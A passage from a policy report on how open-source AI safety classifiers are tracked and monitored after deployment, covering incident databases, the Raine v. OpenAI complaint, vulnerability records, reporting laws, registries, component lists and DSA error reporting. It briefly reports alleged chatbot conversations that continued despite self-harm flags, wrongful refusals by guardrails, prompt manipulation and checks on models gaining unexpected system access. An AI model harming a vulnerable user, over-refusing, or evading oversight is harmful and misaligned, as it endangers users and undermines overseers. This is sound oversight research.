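The tracker's labels are also hard to check, because experts disagree about them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. After the team revised its instructions, the best model agreed with the reviewers' joint verdicts at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But the team tested the new instructions on the same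 ten incidents it had used to write them, so the result may not hold for the other 1,590.

### Is there a field for the guardrail?

To learn from a failure, an investigator would want to know at least which safeguard was present, which version it was, whether it was on, and whether it fired. The table shows where the AIID's basic record and the OECD's proposed reporting form come closest to recording these facts. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD form, which has 29 items, seven of them mandatory.

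| Fact | AIID record | OECD form |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard present | "Implicated systems", if a source names it | Optional "name and version" of the AI system |
| Version | Same field | Same item |
| On at the time | None | None |
| Fired | None | None; "failure to act" is one option for how the AI was involved |

"Failure to act" could describe either a classifier that missed a threat or a car that didn't brake. The OECD's form also covers "actions taken", such as prevention or mitigation. A company could mention its guardrail there or describe only what it did after the harm.

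The AIID also hosts more detailed classification schemes, including one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with about 70 fields. The fields listed in the AIID's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* cover deaths, injuries, the involvement of minors and whether one AI was interacting with another, but not safeguards. Annotators could mention a classifier in the free-text field for "AI tools and methods", but according to the instructions, they will probably lack the information to fill it in. CSET stopped this work in June 2024 after annotating nearly 300 incidents.

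The AI Incident Database's *GMF* describes another scheme, which focuses on technical causes. Because news reports often lack technical detail, annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it. The most common known cause is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. That label would fit a guardrail that failed on a new slang term, but it would also fit most other AI systems that fail on unfamiliar input. Since the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025), the MIT tracker has shown a diagram of potential causes for each incident. The diagram might suggest that a safeguard failed, but it can't supply a version number that is missing from the sources.

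The missing fields matter even for sorting incidents into types. In slides for the American standards agency NIST, McGregor argues that misuse becomes a security matter "in the presence of guardrails". He counts it as a security incident when a hosted model answers a request it is not supposed to answer. Applying this rule requires knowing whether there was a guardrail.

### A case in which the classifier did fire

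In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safeguard ended the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

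The moderation system was OpenAI's own, not an open-source guardrail, but the case shows why the four facts matter. If the complaint is right, the classifier worked and the failure lay in what happened after it fired, so a more accurate classifier would not have fixed the problem. Someone who read only that a chatbot had harmed a vulnerable teenager might conclude that the classifier was poor and recommend a better one. The figures in the complaint indicate that a safeguard was on and that it fired, but they don't show which version it was.

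An AIID record that followed the guide would name OpenAI as developer and deployer and list ChatGPT among the implicated systems, but it would have no field for the 377 flags. However, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to save the complete text of every source, so if the editors attached the complaint, a researcher could find the flags by searching the text. Searching all the attached court filings for words such as "flagged" and "moderation" would be an easy way to look for similar cases.

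The OECD's monitor is less likely to capture such details. It summarizes an event when it first adds it and collects further articles for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. In the Raine case, the flags became public four months after the death. Facts about safeguards will often come out this late, because they are in the company's logs and it may take a lawsuit to get them.

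### Why incident counts are not failure rates

Both collections depend mostly on what journalists and courts make public. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to overrepresent wealthy countries, well-known companies and English-language reporting, and to miss harms inside private organisations. Press attention also shifts over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some have a growing share, some have a shrinking share, and others come and go. A fall in reports about chatbots could therefore reflect better guardrails or less press interest. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents, which leaves fewer records about the chat assistants that text classifiers usually protect.

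The collections also don't record how much each system is used, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. Suppose guardrail A works well and is very widely used, while guardrail B works poorly and is rarely used. Each product using either guardrail receives 1,000 dangerous requests a year, and one miss in 1,000 reaches the news.

| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Products using it | 1,000 | 10 |
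| Dangerous requests | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Share missed | 5% | 50% |
| Dangerous requests missed | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Incidents in the news | 50 | 5 |
| Incidents per million dangerous requests | 50 | 500 |

Guardrail A has ten times as many incidents as B, although B misses ten times as large a share of dangerous requests. A company that chose the guardrail with fewer incidents would pick the worse one. Nobody knows the real number of dangerous requests, but deployers know roughly how many messages they check. Incidents per million messages would therefore be a fairer comparison than a bare count, though a guardrail would still look worse if its users attracted more attackers.

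The OECD's form has an optional item for "breadth of deployment", with options ranging from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. This gives only a rough indication of use, because a guardrail that checks a thousand messages a day could fall into the same widest category as one that checks a billion.

#### What never becomes an incident

The AIID normally doesn't record a dangerous request that a guardrail stops, because an event counts as a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. In the guide's example, it is a near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. By the same rule, Llama Guard blocking a request for bomb-making instructions is not an incident. The event could be an incident if Llama Guard missed the request and a teacher saw the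 answer and stepped in.

The rule is sensible for a database of harms. Without it, the homework company in the million-message example would have 4,250 incidents to report every day. But the rule also means the AIID records the dangerous messages a guardrail misses but not the ones it catches, and calculating recall requires both. Even a complete record of harms would not show what share of dangerous messages the guardrail had stopped.

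Wrongful blocks are nearly as hard to find in incident reports. Atherton and McGregor include harm from a system's omissions, so a record could cover a pupil who wrote about abuse at home and got a refusal instead of a helpline number. But they write that a failure to answer is not enough without a documented consequence. The pupil probably doesn't know that a classifier was responsible, and is unlikely to tell a journalist. A guardrail could therefore refuse far too much without appearing in any incident report.

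#### Repeated failures under different names

One guardrail can fail in the same way in many products, but incident reports may not show that the failures are related. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with self-driving cars, where reports of separate accidents often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. The AIID has a category for "variants", which are distinct incidents with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. But editors can link incidents as variants only if they know which system was involved. If ten companies used Llama Guard 3 and it missed the same slang term at each of them, the AIID could end up with ten apparently unrelated incidents under ten product names.

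A product can also change substantially while keeping its brand name, as Atherton and McGregor warn. "Llama Guard", for example, covers several generations of models, and the tests in the previous section found large differences between them.

### What software vulnerability records add

Software security has a much more exact system for recording flaws. GitHub, the code-hosting site, publishes advisories that list the affected package and versions, the severity of the flaw and the type of weakness that caused it. A company can check an advisory against its list of installed software and know within minutes whether it needs to update.

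*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related software. It found no new kinds of coding weakness. The most common weaknesses were long-familiar ones, such as letting outsiders insert commands or code into a program. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

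They then read 100 of the advisories closely to see how the language model was involved. In 44, the risk came from the software supply chain, meaning the outside components a product depends on. In 20, the model had too much power to act, and in 18, an attacker could manipulate it through its prompts. Several of these problems often occurred together. For example, a manipulated prompt might lead the model to pass a harmful instruction to a tool that carried it out. The advisories have no structured field for the model's role, so the researchers had to work it out by hand. They also had to check manually which advisories were relevant, since 35 of the 295 concerned packages essentially unrelated to language models.

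Shifat and colleagues don't report separate figures for guardrails, but guardrail software does have flaws of this kind. CVE-2024-45858, a public vulnerability record from 2024, describes a flaw in versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.10 of the Guardrails AI framework. A malicious file could run an attacker's code on the computer that loaded it, so installing the safety tool added a security risk. Flaws in surrounding software also matter. One advisory in the study concerns vLLM, and a company that runs Llama Guard on vLLM would need to act on it even if the advisory never mentions Llama Guard.

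These records identify the software version involved, which incident databases don't, but they cover a different kind of failure. CVE-2024-45858 can be fixed by installing a later version. A classifier that misses 15% of unsafe messages isn't defective in that sense, because every classifier misses some, and its developer may have published the figure. None of the 100 advisories fell under "misinformation", one of the ten risk categories the researchers used. The researchers suggest this may reflect what people report rather than an absence of risk. An advisory also doesn't show how many products ran the affected version or whether anyone exploited the flaw in them.

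### Would the law require a report?

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for "adverse event reporting", a system for collecting reports of harm from AI already in use. They argue that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so governments need to learn what goes wrong in practice. Existing regulators could then act on many of the problems, and the reports would show where regulators lack the authority to act.

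California passed a law with a reporting duty, SB 53, a few months later. New York and the European Union have laws with similar duties:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
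| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread cases | December 2027 for most systems |

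The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028.

None of these laws would reliably produce a record of an open-source classifier's failure. SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the homework company trains no such model. The law also limits "critical safety incidents" to extreme events, such as injuries after a developer loses control of a model, or a catastrophe that harms more than 50 people. Dangerous advice to one pupil would not qualify. A developer that has to report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer might mention a failed guardrail in the description but doesn't have to. The reports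 are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries.

The EU's high-risk rules are more relevant because they apply to particular uses of AI, not just to the largest models. In education, they cover systems that decide on admissions, mark pupils' work or watch for cheating. The homework company's assistant probably falls outside these rules if it only answers questions. If it also graded pupils and a serious incident followed, the company would have to report and investigate it. An investigator would have good reason to examine the guardrail's logs, but the law does not specifically require anyone to state which classifier was running or what it decided.

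Bommasani and colleagues note that lawmakers can set the threshold for such duties by computing power or by a model's impact, such as its number of users. A threshold based on computing power reaches Meta or OpenAI, which usually can't see how a downloaded guardrail classifier performs, while one based on a product's users could reach the deployers, which have the logs.

### What a useful record would contain

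Adding a general field for causes would help only a little. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes new fields for an incident's severity, causes and harms. If someone wrote "guardrail failure" under causes, a reader still wouldn't know whether the classifier was wrong, switched off or ignored.

Seven fields would be enough to separate these cases. The example imagines that the homework company's assistant gave a pupil dangerous advice about dieting:

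| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Guardrails that could have checked the message or reply | Llama Guard 3 8B, run through NeMo Guardrails |
| Exact version, policy and threshold | Original weights; standard categories; 0.5 |
| Whether each check was on | On for pupils' messages, off for replies |
| Verdict | Message scored 0.12, "safe"; no verdict on the reply |
| What the software did | Let both through |
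| Source of these facts | The company's logs |
| Messages and replies checked that month | 30 million messages, no replies |

An investigator reading these entries would look first at the missing check on replies, because the pupil may have asked an innocent question that Llama Guard was right to pass. If the reply had been checked and the same harm had occurred, a "safe" verdict would suggest a fault in the classifier, and an "unsafe" verdict would suggest a problem with the company's settings. The last field would also provide the count of total use that incident databases lack.

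Every field needs separate options for "none" and "unknown". If editors left the first field blank whenever the sources didn't mention a guardrail, researchers might count hundreds of products as unprotected when nobody had checked. The AIID's distinction between "known" and "potential" causes would also work well here, since a company's logs are much better evidence than a journalist's guess.

Only the deployer can fill in most of the fields in an incident report, and it has little reason to publish evidence that could help someone sue it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the anonymity of reporters as one of the main design choices. A company might report a guardrail failure honestly if the body receiving the report kept the company's name private and published only the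 guardrail's name, its version and the type of failure. Other users of the same version could then check their own logs for the same problem.

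## What has been proposed for monitoring safety tools after deployment?

Better incident records would help explain failures, but they wouldn't show how many products use a guardrail or how well it performs in ordinary use. Post-deployment monitoring, which measures a system once it is in real use, could supply some of this information. Most proposals for it concern AI systems in general and would need to be adapted to guardrails.

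### What practitioners told NIST

The American standards agency NIST has published a broad review of the problems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in spring 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six categories. For the homework company's guardrail, these would cover questions such as:

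- functionality: does Llama Guard still catch what it caught last term?
- operations: how quickly does it return a verdict, and how often does it return none?
- human factors: what do pupils do after a refusal?
- security: can pupils get round it with a jailbreak?
- compliance: does it satisfy the law and the schools' rules?
- large-scale impacts: does wide use of such guardrails change where children go for help?

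Participants reported that they had no trusted standards for monitoring. They were often unsure what to measure, whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, or how to respond to unusual results. One participant said that teams calculate their metrics differently for each use, which makes shared monitoring tools hard to build. Policy-based guardrails would make this problem worse, since each deployer writes its own definition of an error.

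They also described information sharing between companies as immature. One participant said there is no web standard for discovering which sites use AI or which models they run. Such a standard would help considerably in identifying the products that use guardrails, if it covered safety classifiers as well as main models. Another participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Meta faces both difficulties with the first Prompt Guard. It can recommend the newer version but can't remove the old one from other companies' servers.

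Rao and colleagues expressly exclude measuring adoption to keep their subject manageable. Even if companies solved every problem in the review, nobody would necessarily know how many products had a guardrail switched on. The review catalogues problems but sets no rules. In *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the review, NIST invites comments on how it could best support monitoring, so guidance may follow.

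### A plan for governments

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should lead this monitoring because companies have little incentive to share what they know. The paper proposes that governments connect information about which products contain a model, how people use those products, and what harm follows. For guardrails, this would supply the usage figures that incident databases lack. A regulator could then calculate, for example, the rate of incidents involving Llama Guard 3 per message it checked.

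Their first recommendation is to prioritise incident reporting and link each incident to the AI system's use. A government could start cheaply by cataloguing public reports, then consider creating an ombudsman for citizens' complaints or requiring reports of major incidents. California and New York have since passed reporting laws, and some of the EU's duties have taken effect. However, none of these laws specifically requires a company to identify the guardrail involved.

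The second proposal is to collect information through voluntary reporting, compulsory reporting or independent researchers. Voluntary reporting is flexible, but the companies most willing to help will supply most of the data. Stein and colleagues point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies and can also compel businesses to answer surveys.

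A compulsory survey would suit guardrails because it could avoid the self-selected samples of the surveys discussed earlier. If 7.5% of products had a named guardrail that could block messages, a random sample of 1,000 products would usually give an estimate between about 6% and 9%. The EU AI Act has a narrower requirement that providers of high-risk systems monitor them after sale, and the homework company's assistant probably isn't high-risk.

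The third recommendation is that governments request specific figures and hire people who can analyse them. The suggested figures include the volume of use, use by industry, and the numbers of declined requests and closed accounts. Stein and colleagues think the last two could help measure how well safeguards work. They also warn that companies might look less hard for misuse if they had to report it, and that the figures could help attackers. The count of declined requests, like the enforcement totals discussed earlier, would include wrongful refusals.

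NIST's workshops were a small step towards the expertise that Stein and colleagues want governments to build, but the workshops collected opinions rather than usage data.

The fourth proposal is to support technical methods that make AI activity easier to see, such as watermarks in AI-generated content and identifiers for AI agents. A similar label could record which guardrail had checked a reply. Rao and colleagues describe agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature.

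Open weights would make the whole plan harder to carry out because so many small operators run their own copies. A government could already ask Cloudflare for its Llama Guard figures, but it would have to identify small operators, such as the homework company, before it could ask for theirs.

### Would a register of AI models help?

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a central database of frontier models, the most capable ones. Developers would register a model before releasing it and check the entry twice a year. Each entry would include a summary of how the developer monitors the model after release, along with details such as the model's size, training data, test results and open-source status. The register would not be a licensing scheme, but developers that failed to register would face fines.

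The proposed threshold would exclude nearly all open-source guardrails, because it lies just above the most capable models of 2024. Llama Guard 3 8B is based on a model that Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/140 of the 10²⁶ at which the 2023 US executive order required developers to report.

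Lowering the registration threshold to include guardrails would add many small models to the register, but its entries would still describe models rather than the products that use them. McKernon and colleagues suggest requiring companies that use a frontier model to verify that it is registered. If those companies also had to record which products use it, the register would begin to measure adoption.

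An older register comes closer to this. McKernon and colleagues describe how New York City began in 2019 to list the algorithmic tools its agencies use, with each tool's purpose and the date it entered use. A similar register for guardrails would record integration and perhaps activation. A city could maintain one for its own departments, but it would not cover private companies.

National registers have developed unevenly. China requires developers of certain algorithms to file basic information, and the EU AI Act creates a register of high-risk systems. In the United States, the AI policy database AGORA lists the 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct. According to PPC Land, a 2026 order provides for a 30-day government review of frontier models before release. That review is too early to show how a model or a guardrail performs in use.

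### Lists of the components in a product

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security non-profit OWASP, both have fields for AI models. The homework company's list could name Llama Guard 3 8B, its supplier and its licence. It could also include a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Altering the file changes the hash, so the hash would distinguish Meta's original weights from a quantised or fine-tuned copy.

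If companies published these lists at a standard web address, researchers could collect thousands of them automatically and count the products that include each guardrail. This would meet much of the need the NIST participant described for a discovery standard. Attackers could read the lists too, so companies might prefer to give them only to customers, a regulator or a trusted research group.

The lists would show integration but not the later stages of adoption. In April, the homework company's list would have included Llama Guard even though Llama Guard wasn't checking any messages. SPDX has an optional field for the decision threshold used to produce a reported test result, but the live product may use a different threshold.

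Some guardrails would also be missing from a software inventory. A scanner that checks only installed packages would find NeMo Guardrails but could miss model weights that a server downloads at startup. A company that uses Llama Guard through Cloudflare would also have to list outside services, which CycloneDX allows.

Deployers would pay for the component lists, but software can produce most of the entries, so the continuing cost should be low. Formats for the lists are ready to use. As adopted in 2024, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of many digital products to draw up such a list from December 2027. The list must cover at least the product's top-level components, and makers don't have to publish it.

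### Public descriptions of safeguards

A company could instead describe its safeguards on one page of its product documentation, stating which classifier checks pupils' messages, whether it also checks replies, what happens to flagged text and when the company last changed these settings. Unlike a component list, this would cover all four stages of adoption. Cloudflare's AI Gateway documentation already explains most of this for the service itself, but not what each customer has chosen.

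The deployer would need perhaps a few hours to write the page, plus a little time to update it after each change. Readers would have to trust the deployer, and the page could easily go out of date. It would show how often the guardrail was wrong only if the deployer measured the guardrail's errors and included them.

EU law has a comparable requirement for online platforms. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), platforms must describe their automated moderation, its precise purposes and the safeguards they apply to it, in up to 5,000 characters per answer. That is ample space to name a classifier and its version, but platforms aren't expressly required to give either, so one could accurately describe an open-source guardrail without revealing which one it uses.

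Descriptions can also become a formality. Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on constitutional law, criticised platforms' reports under the same EU legislation for not explaining their methods or how well their measures worked. A fixed list of questions about settings would be harder to answer vaguely.

### Shared tests on deployers' own rules

The ROOST Model Community, which supports gpt-oss-safeguard and other open safety models, is trying to make testing more relevant to individual deployers. Ponak and colleagues announced a workshop for 27 October 2026 where deployers could run a policy they already use on several models and see where the verdicts differed. The organisers planned to share the findings with the wider community.

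The homework company could bring a policy that allows history questions about massacres but restricts advice on dieting, along with a few hundred old messages that its staff had labelled. Testing models on these messages should predict the errors the company would see better than a public benchmark does. If many deployers shared their results, a new deployer could see which models tend to work well with which kinds of rule. However, the results would depend on the messages each company chose, and they wouldn't show whether the company went on to use any of the models.

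The company could publish its policy and the number of errors, but privacy would probably prevent it from publishing its pupils' messages, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the labels were reasonable. It might write artificial messages to share instead, but they would make the test less realistic.

ROOST, a charity, and Musubi, the company that makes the safety model PolicyLM, organised the workshop. Deployers contribute their own time. PolicyLM was one of the models available for testing, so Musubi has a commercial interest in how it compares. An independent organiser would reduce that concern but would need another source of funding.

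### Pooling error figures

Deployers that audit their guardrails could also send the results to a neutral organisation, which would publish combined figures for each guardrail version. The homework company could then see whether its error rate was normal. Developers would learn where their classifiers do badly, perhaps in a particular language, without receiving anyone's messages.

Pooling could also make better use of small audits. A company that finds no misses in a random sample of 2,000 passed messages can conclude only that its miss rate is probably below 0.15%. If ten companies of equal size get the same result, the upper limit for their average miss rate falls to 0.015%. But an average of 0.015% could hide a serious problem, because one company's guardrail could miss 0.15% while the others missed nothing. The organisation should therefore publish the spread of results as well as the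 average, if there are enough companies to keep each one anonymous.

Companies that pool their error rates would also have to report their policies, thresholds and sampling methods, because otherwise the pool would mix different definitions of an error. They would pay for the reviewing, while a charity, industry group or government could fund the organisation that combines the results. Careful companies would probably be more willing to join, so the pooled rates might understate the error rates of deployers as a whole.

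Child safety may be a good place to start monitoring deployed safety tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that the science in this area is comparatively mature, and that the main barrier for detection tools and classifiers is standardisation and adoption. ROOST's project to map the accuracy of child-safety detection tools could help with standardisation. Covering prompt attacks or self-harm would take a broader effort.

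### What happened when the EU required error figures

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already makes error reporting compulsory for online platforms. They must publish figures on their content moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of automated systems, under rules set by the European Commission. Very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. A similar breakdown for guardrails would be valuable because their performance can vary greatly between languages.

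Until recently, every platform chose its own format for its transparency reports. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that a common template now applies, and that the largest platforms report twice a year and others once a year. The first reports under the template covered July to December 2025. The largest platforms had to publish the next round, covering January to June 2026, by the end of August.

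In *New*, Maynard combined the first round of reports from 30 services in a public dashboard. These reports were the first to follow the template in full, including precision and recall for automated detection tools. Maynard considers them the most comparable data of this kind so far, but warns that comparisons between platforms have important limits.

According to the European Commission, the template now lets researchers easily compare how many moderation decisions platforms make in areas such as scams or the protection of minors. Error rates are harder to compare, because precision depends on how common violations are, and two platforms with identical classifiers can therefore report very different figures.

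A platform's reported recall depends on how it counts misses. Suppose a classifier finds 8,000 violating posts, users report another 1,000, and 3,000 more go unnoticed. If the platform counts only the violations it knows about, it will report a recall of 89%. Auditing a random sample of all posts would put the figure at about 67%. A reader can't compare two platforms' recall without knowing which method each used.

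Platforms may also disagree about what counts as automated. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites earlier research on X, Facebook and Instagram. These platforms disclosed heavy use of fully automated moderation in their reports, but did not describe the actions as fully automated in the EU's public database of individual decisions. If a platform leaves out the cases that a person also reviewed, its error rate may cover a much easier or harder set of decisions than another platform's.

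Trujillo and colleagues then examined the first harmonised reports from eight large social media platforms, along with 630 million database entries. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. X submitted almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the six months was 30.9 days. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. These faults are a good reason to check the precision and recall figures, though they don't show that the figures are wrong.

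The layout of the data can also mislead readers. Maynard notes that Google splits some of its figures into several reports for each service, and that the dashboard treats empty cells as zero or not applicable. A missing figure could therefore look like a zero in a comparison. The dashboard also leaves out the platforms' explanatory notes.

Experience with the DSA suggests that a law can get companies to publish error figures for automated moderation, but that a common template doesn't make those figures comparable. For guardrails, companies would need to report at least the classifier's version, the policy, the share of traffic that was unsafe and how misses were found alongside each figure. A regulator would also have to check a sample of the reports against companies' own records.

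The existing reports might reveal some use of open-source guardrails on platforms. For example, if Wikimedia, whose services are in Maynard's dashboard, began using CoPE-B to moderate live edits, its next report might have to describe this, though that could depend on whether the organisation or its volunteers made the final decisions. A separate chat assistant is less likely to appear in such reports, because lawmakers designed these reporting duties mainly for platforms that host users' content.

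### Outside auditors

An auditor could check much of what the other proposals rely on companies to report. At the homework company, the auditor could read the configuration, send test messages through the live product and have people review a random sample of logged messages. This would show whether Llama Guard was on, whether it could block anything and roughly how often it was wrong. The findings would apply to one product for a limited period, and an engineer could change the settings the next day.

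The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 21 platforms and two search engines, so regular audits are at least feasible for companies of that size. However, auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they audit pays them. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be low-quality without the right incentives, and cite research on drug safety studies.

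A public fund could instead pay auditors to examine a random sample of smaller products each year. The audits could produce national estimates of adoption and error rates, but would provide little information about any particular company outside the sample. Companies would need a legal duty or a strong reason to let the auditors in, since otherwise those with weak guardrails could refuse.

#### The White House timetable

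Six large companies will soon have outside auditors of a different kind. On 3 December 2026, the White House published dates for carrying out a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the companies agreed to:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to check the safety of models |
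| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members review compliance |

The timetable doesn't set a deadline for the auditors to finish or include a commitment to publish their findings. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes the planned controls as checks on alignment, including whether models gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. Those controls might include guardrails, but an auditor could carry out these checks without measuring a guardrail's errors.

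Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, four of the six companies, publish open-source guardrails. Their auditors could answer a few questions about the companies' own products, such as whether Meta's chat assistant uses Llama Guard, but would have no access to the homework company or the many other organisations that run downloaded copies.

### Should small deployers have to monitor their guardrails?

Reaching those organisations would probably require imposing duties on deployers, many of which are small. McKernon and colleagues warn regulators not to overburden start-ups with reporting, and participants in the NIST workshops said companies may avoid monitoring because of its cost.

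The burden would depend heavily on the duty. Stating which guardrail a product uses and whether it can block messages might take an hour. Reviewing 3,000 messages at 20 seconds each would take about 17 hours. Measuring misses as precisely as in the earlier example would require reviewing 120,800 messages, nearly four months of full-time work for one person, which a large platform could staff but a two-person company could not.

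A duty to report errors could also discourage companies from using guardrails. If only companies with guardrails had to report, a company could avoid the work by removing its guardrail. It would also avoid creating records of misses that someone might later use in court.

Exempting small deployers also has risks. A company that installs a guardrail may trust it too much and drop other protections, such as having staff read some conversations. One NIST participant warned that organisations without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". A small company may also have very vulnerable users. One harmful message missed by the guardrail on a counselling app with 5,000 users could do more harm than hundreds missed on a large shopping assistant.

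Whether a monitoring duty would do more good than harm depends partly on how many companies would drop their guardrails in response and how much the others' guardrails would improve, and neither number is known. Suppose 400 small companies use guardrails that catch 70% of dangerous messages, and monitoring would raise that to 80%. If every company receives the same number of dangerous messages, the duty would increase the total caught only if fewer than 50 companies, or one in eight, removed their guardrails. If monitoring raised the rate only to 72%, the limit would be about 11 companies. The calculation leaves out wrongful refusals, which monitoring might also reduce.

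Attaching the duty to the product instead of the guardrail could avoid some of the conflict. For example, every company that offers a chat assistant to children could be required to state which safeguards it uses, even if the answer is "none". Removing the guardrail would then save no paperwork and might look bad to schools. Companies that already monitor their guardrails would have little extra to do.

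Hosting services could report some usage on behalf of their customers. For example, Cloudflare could report how many of its customers have set Llama Guard to block flagged content, so each customer wouldn't have to report it separately. This wouldn't cover companies that run their own copies.

The DSA deals with the problem by exempting most companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover from its transparency reports. This rule is simple, but it could exempt a small company with a popular companion app for teenagers. A better rule for guardrails would probably require basic facts about settings from all deployers in sensitive areas, and error measurements only from those with many users or especially serious risks. Regulators could start with the basic facts and check whether companies give up their guardrails before they require more.
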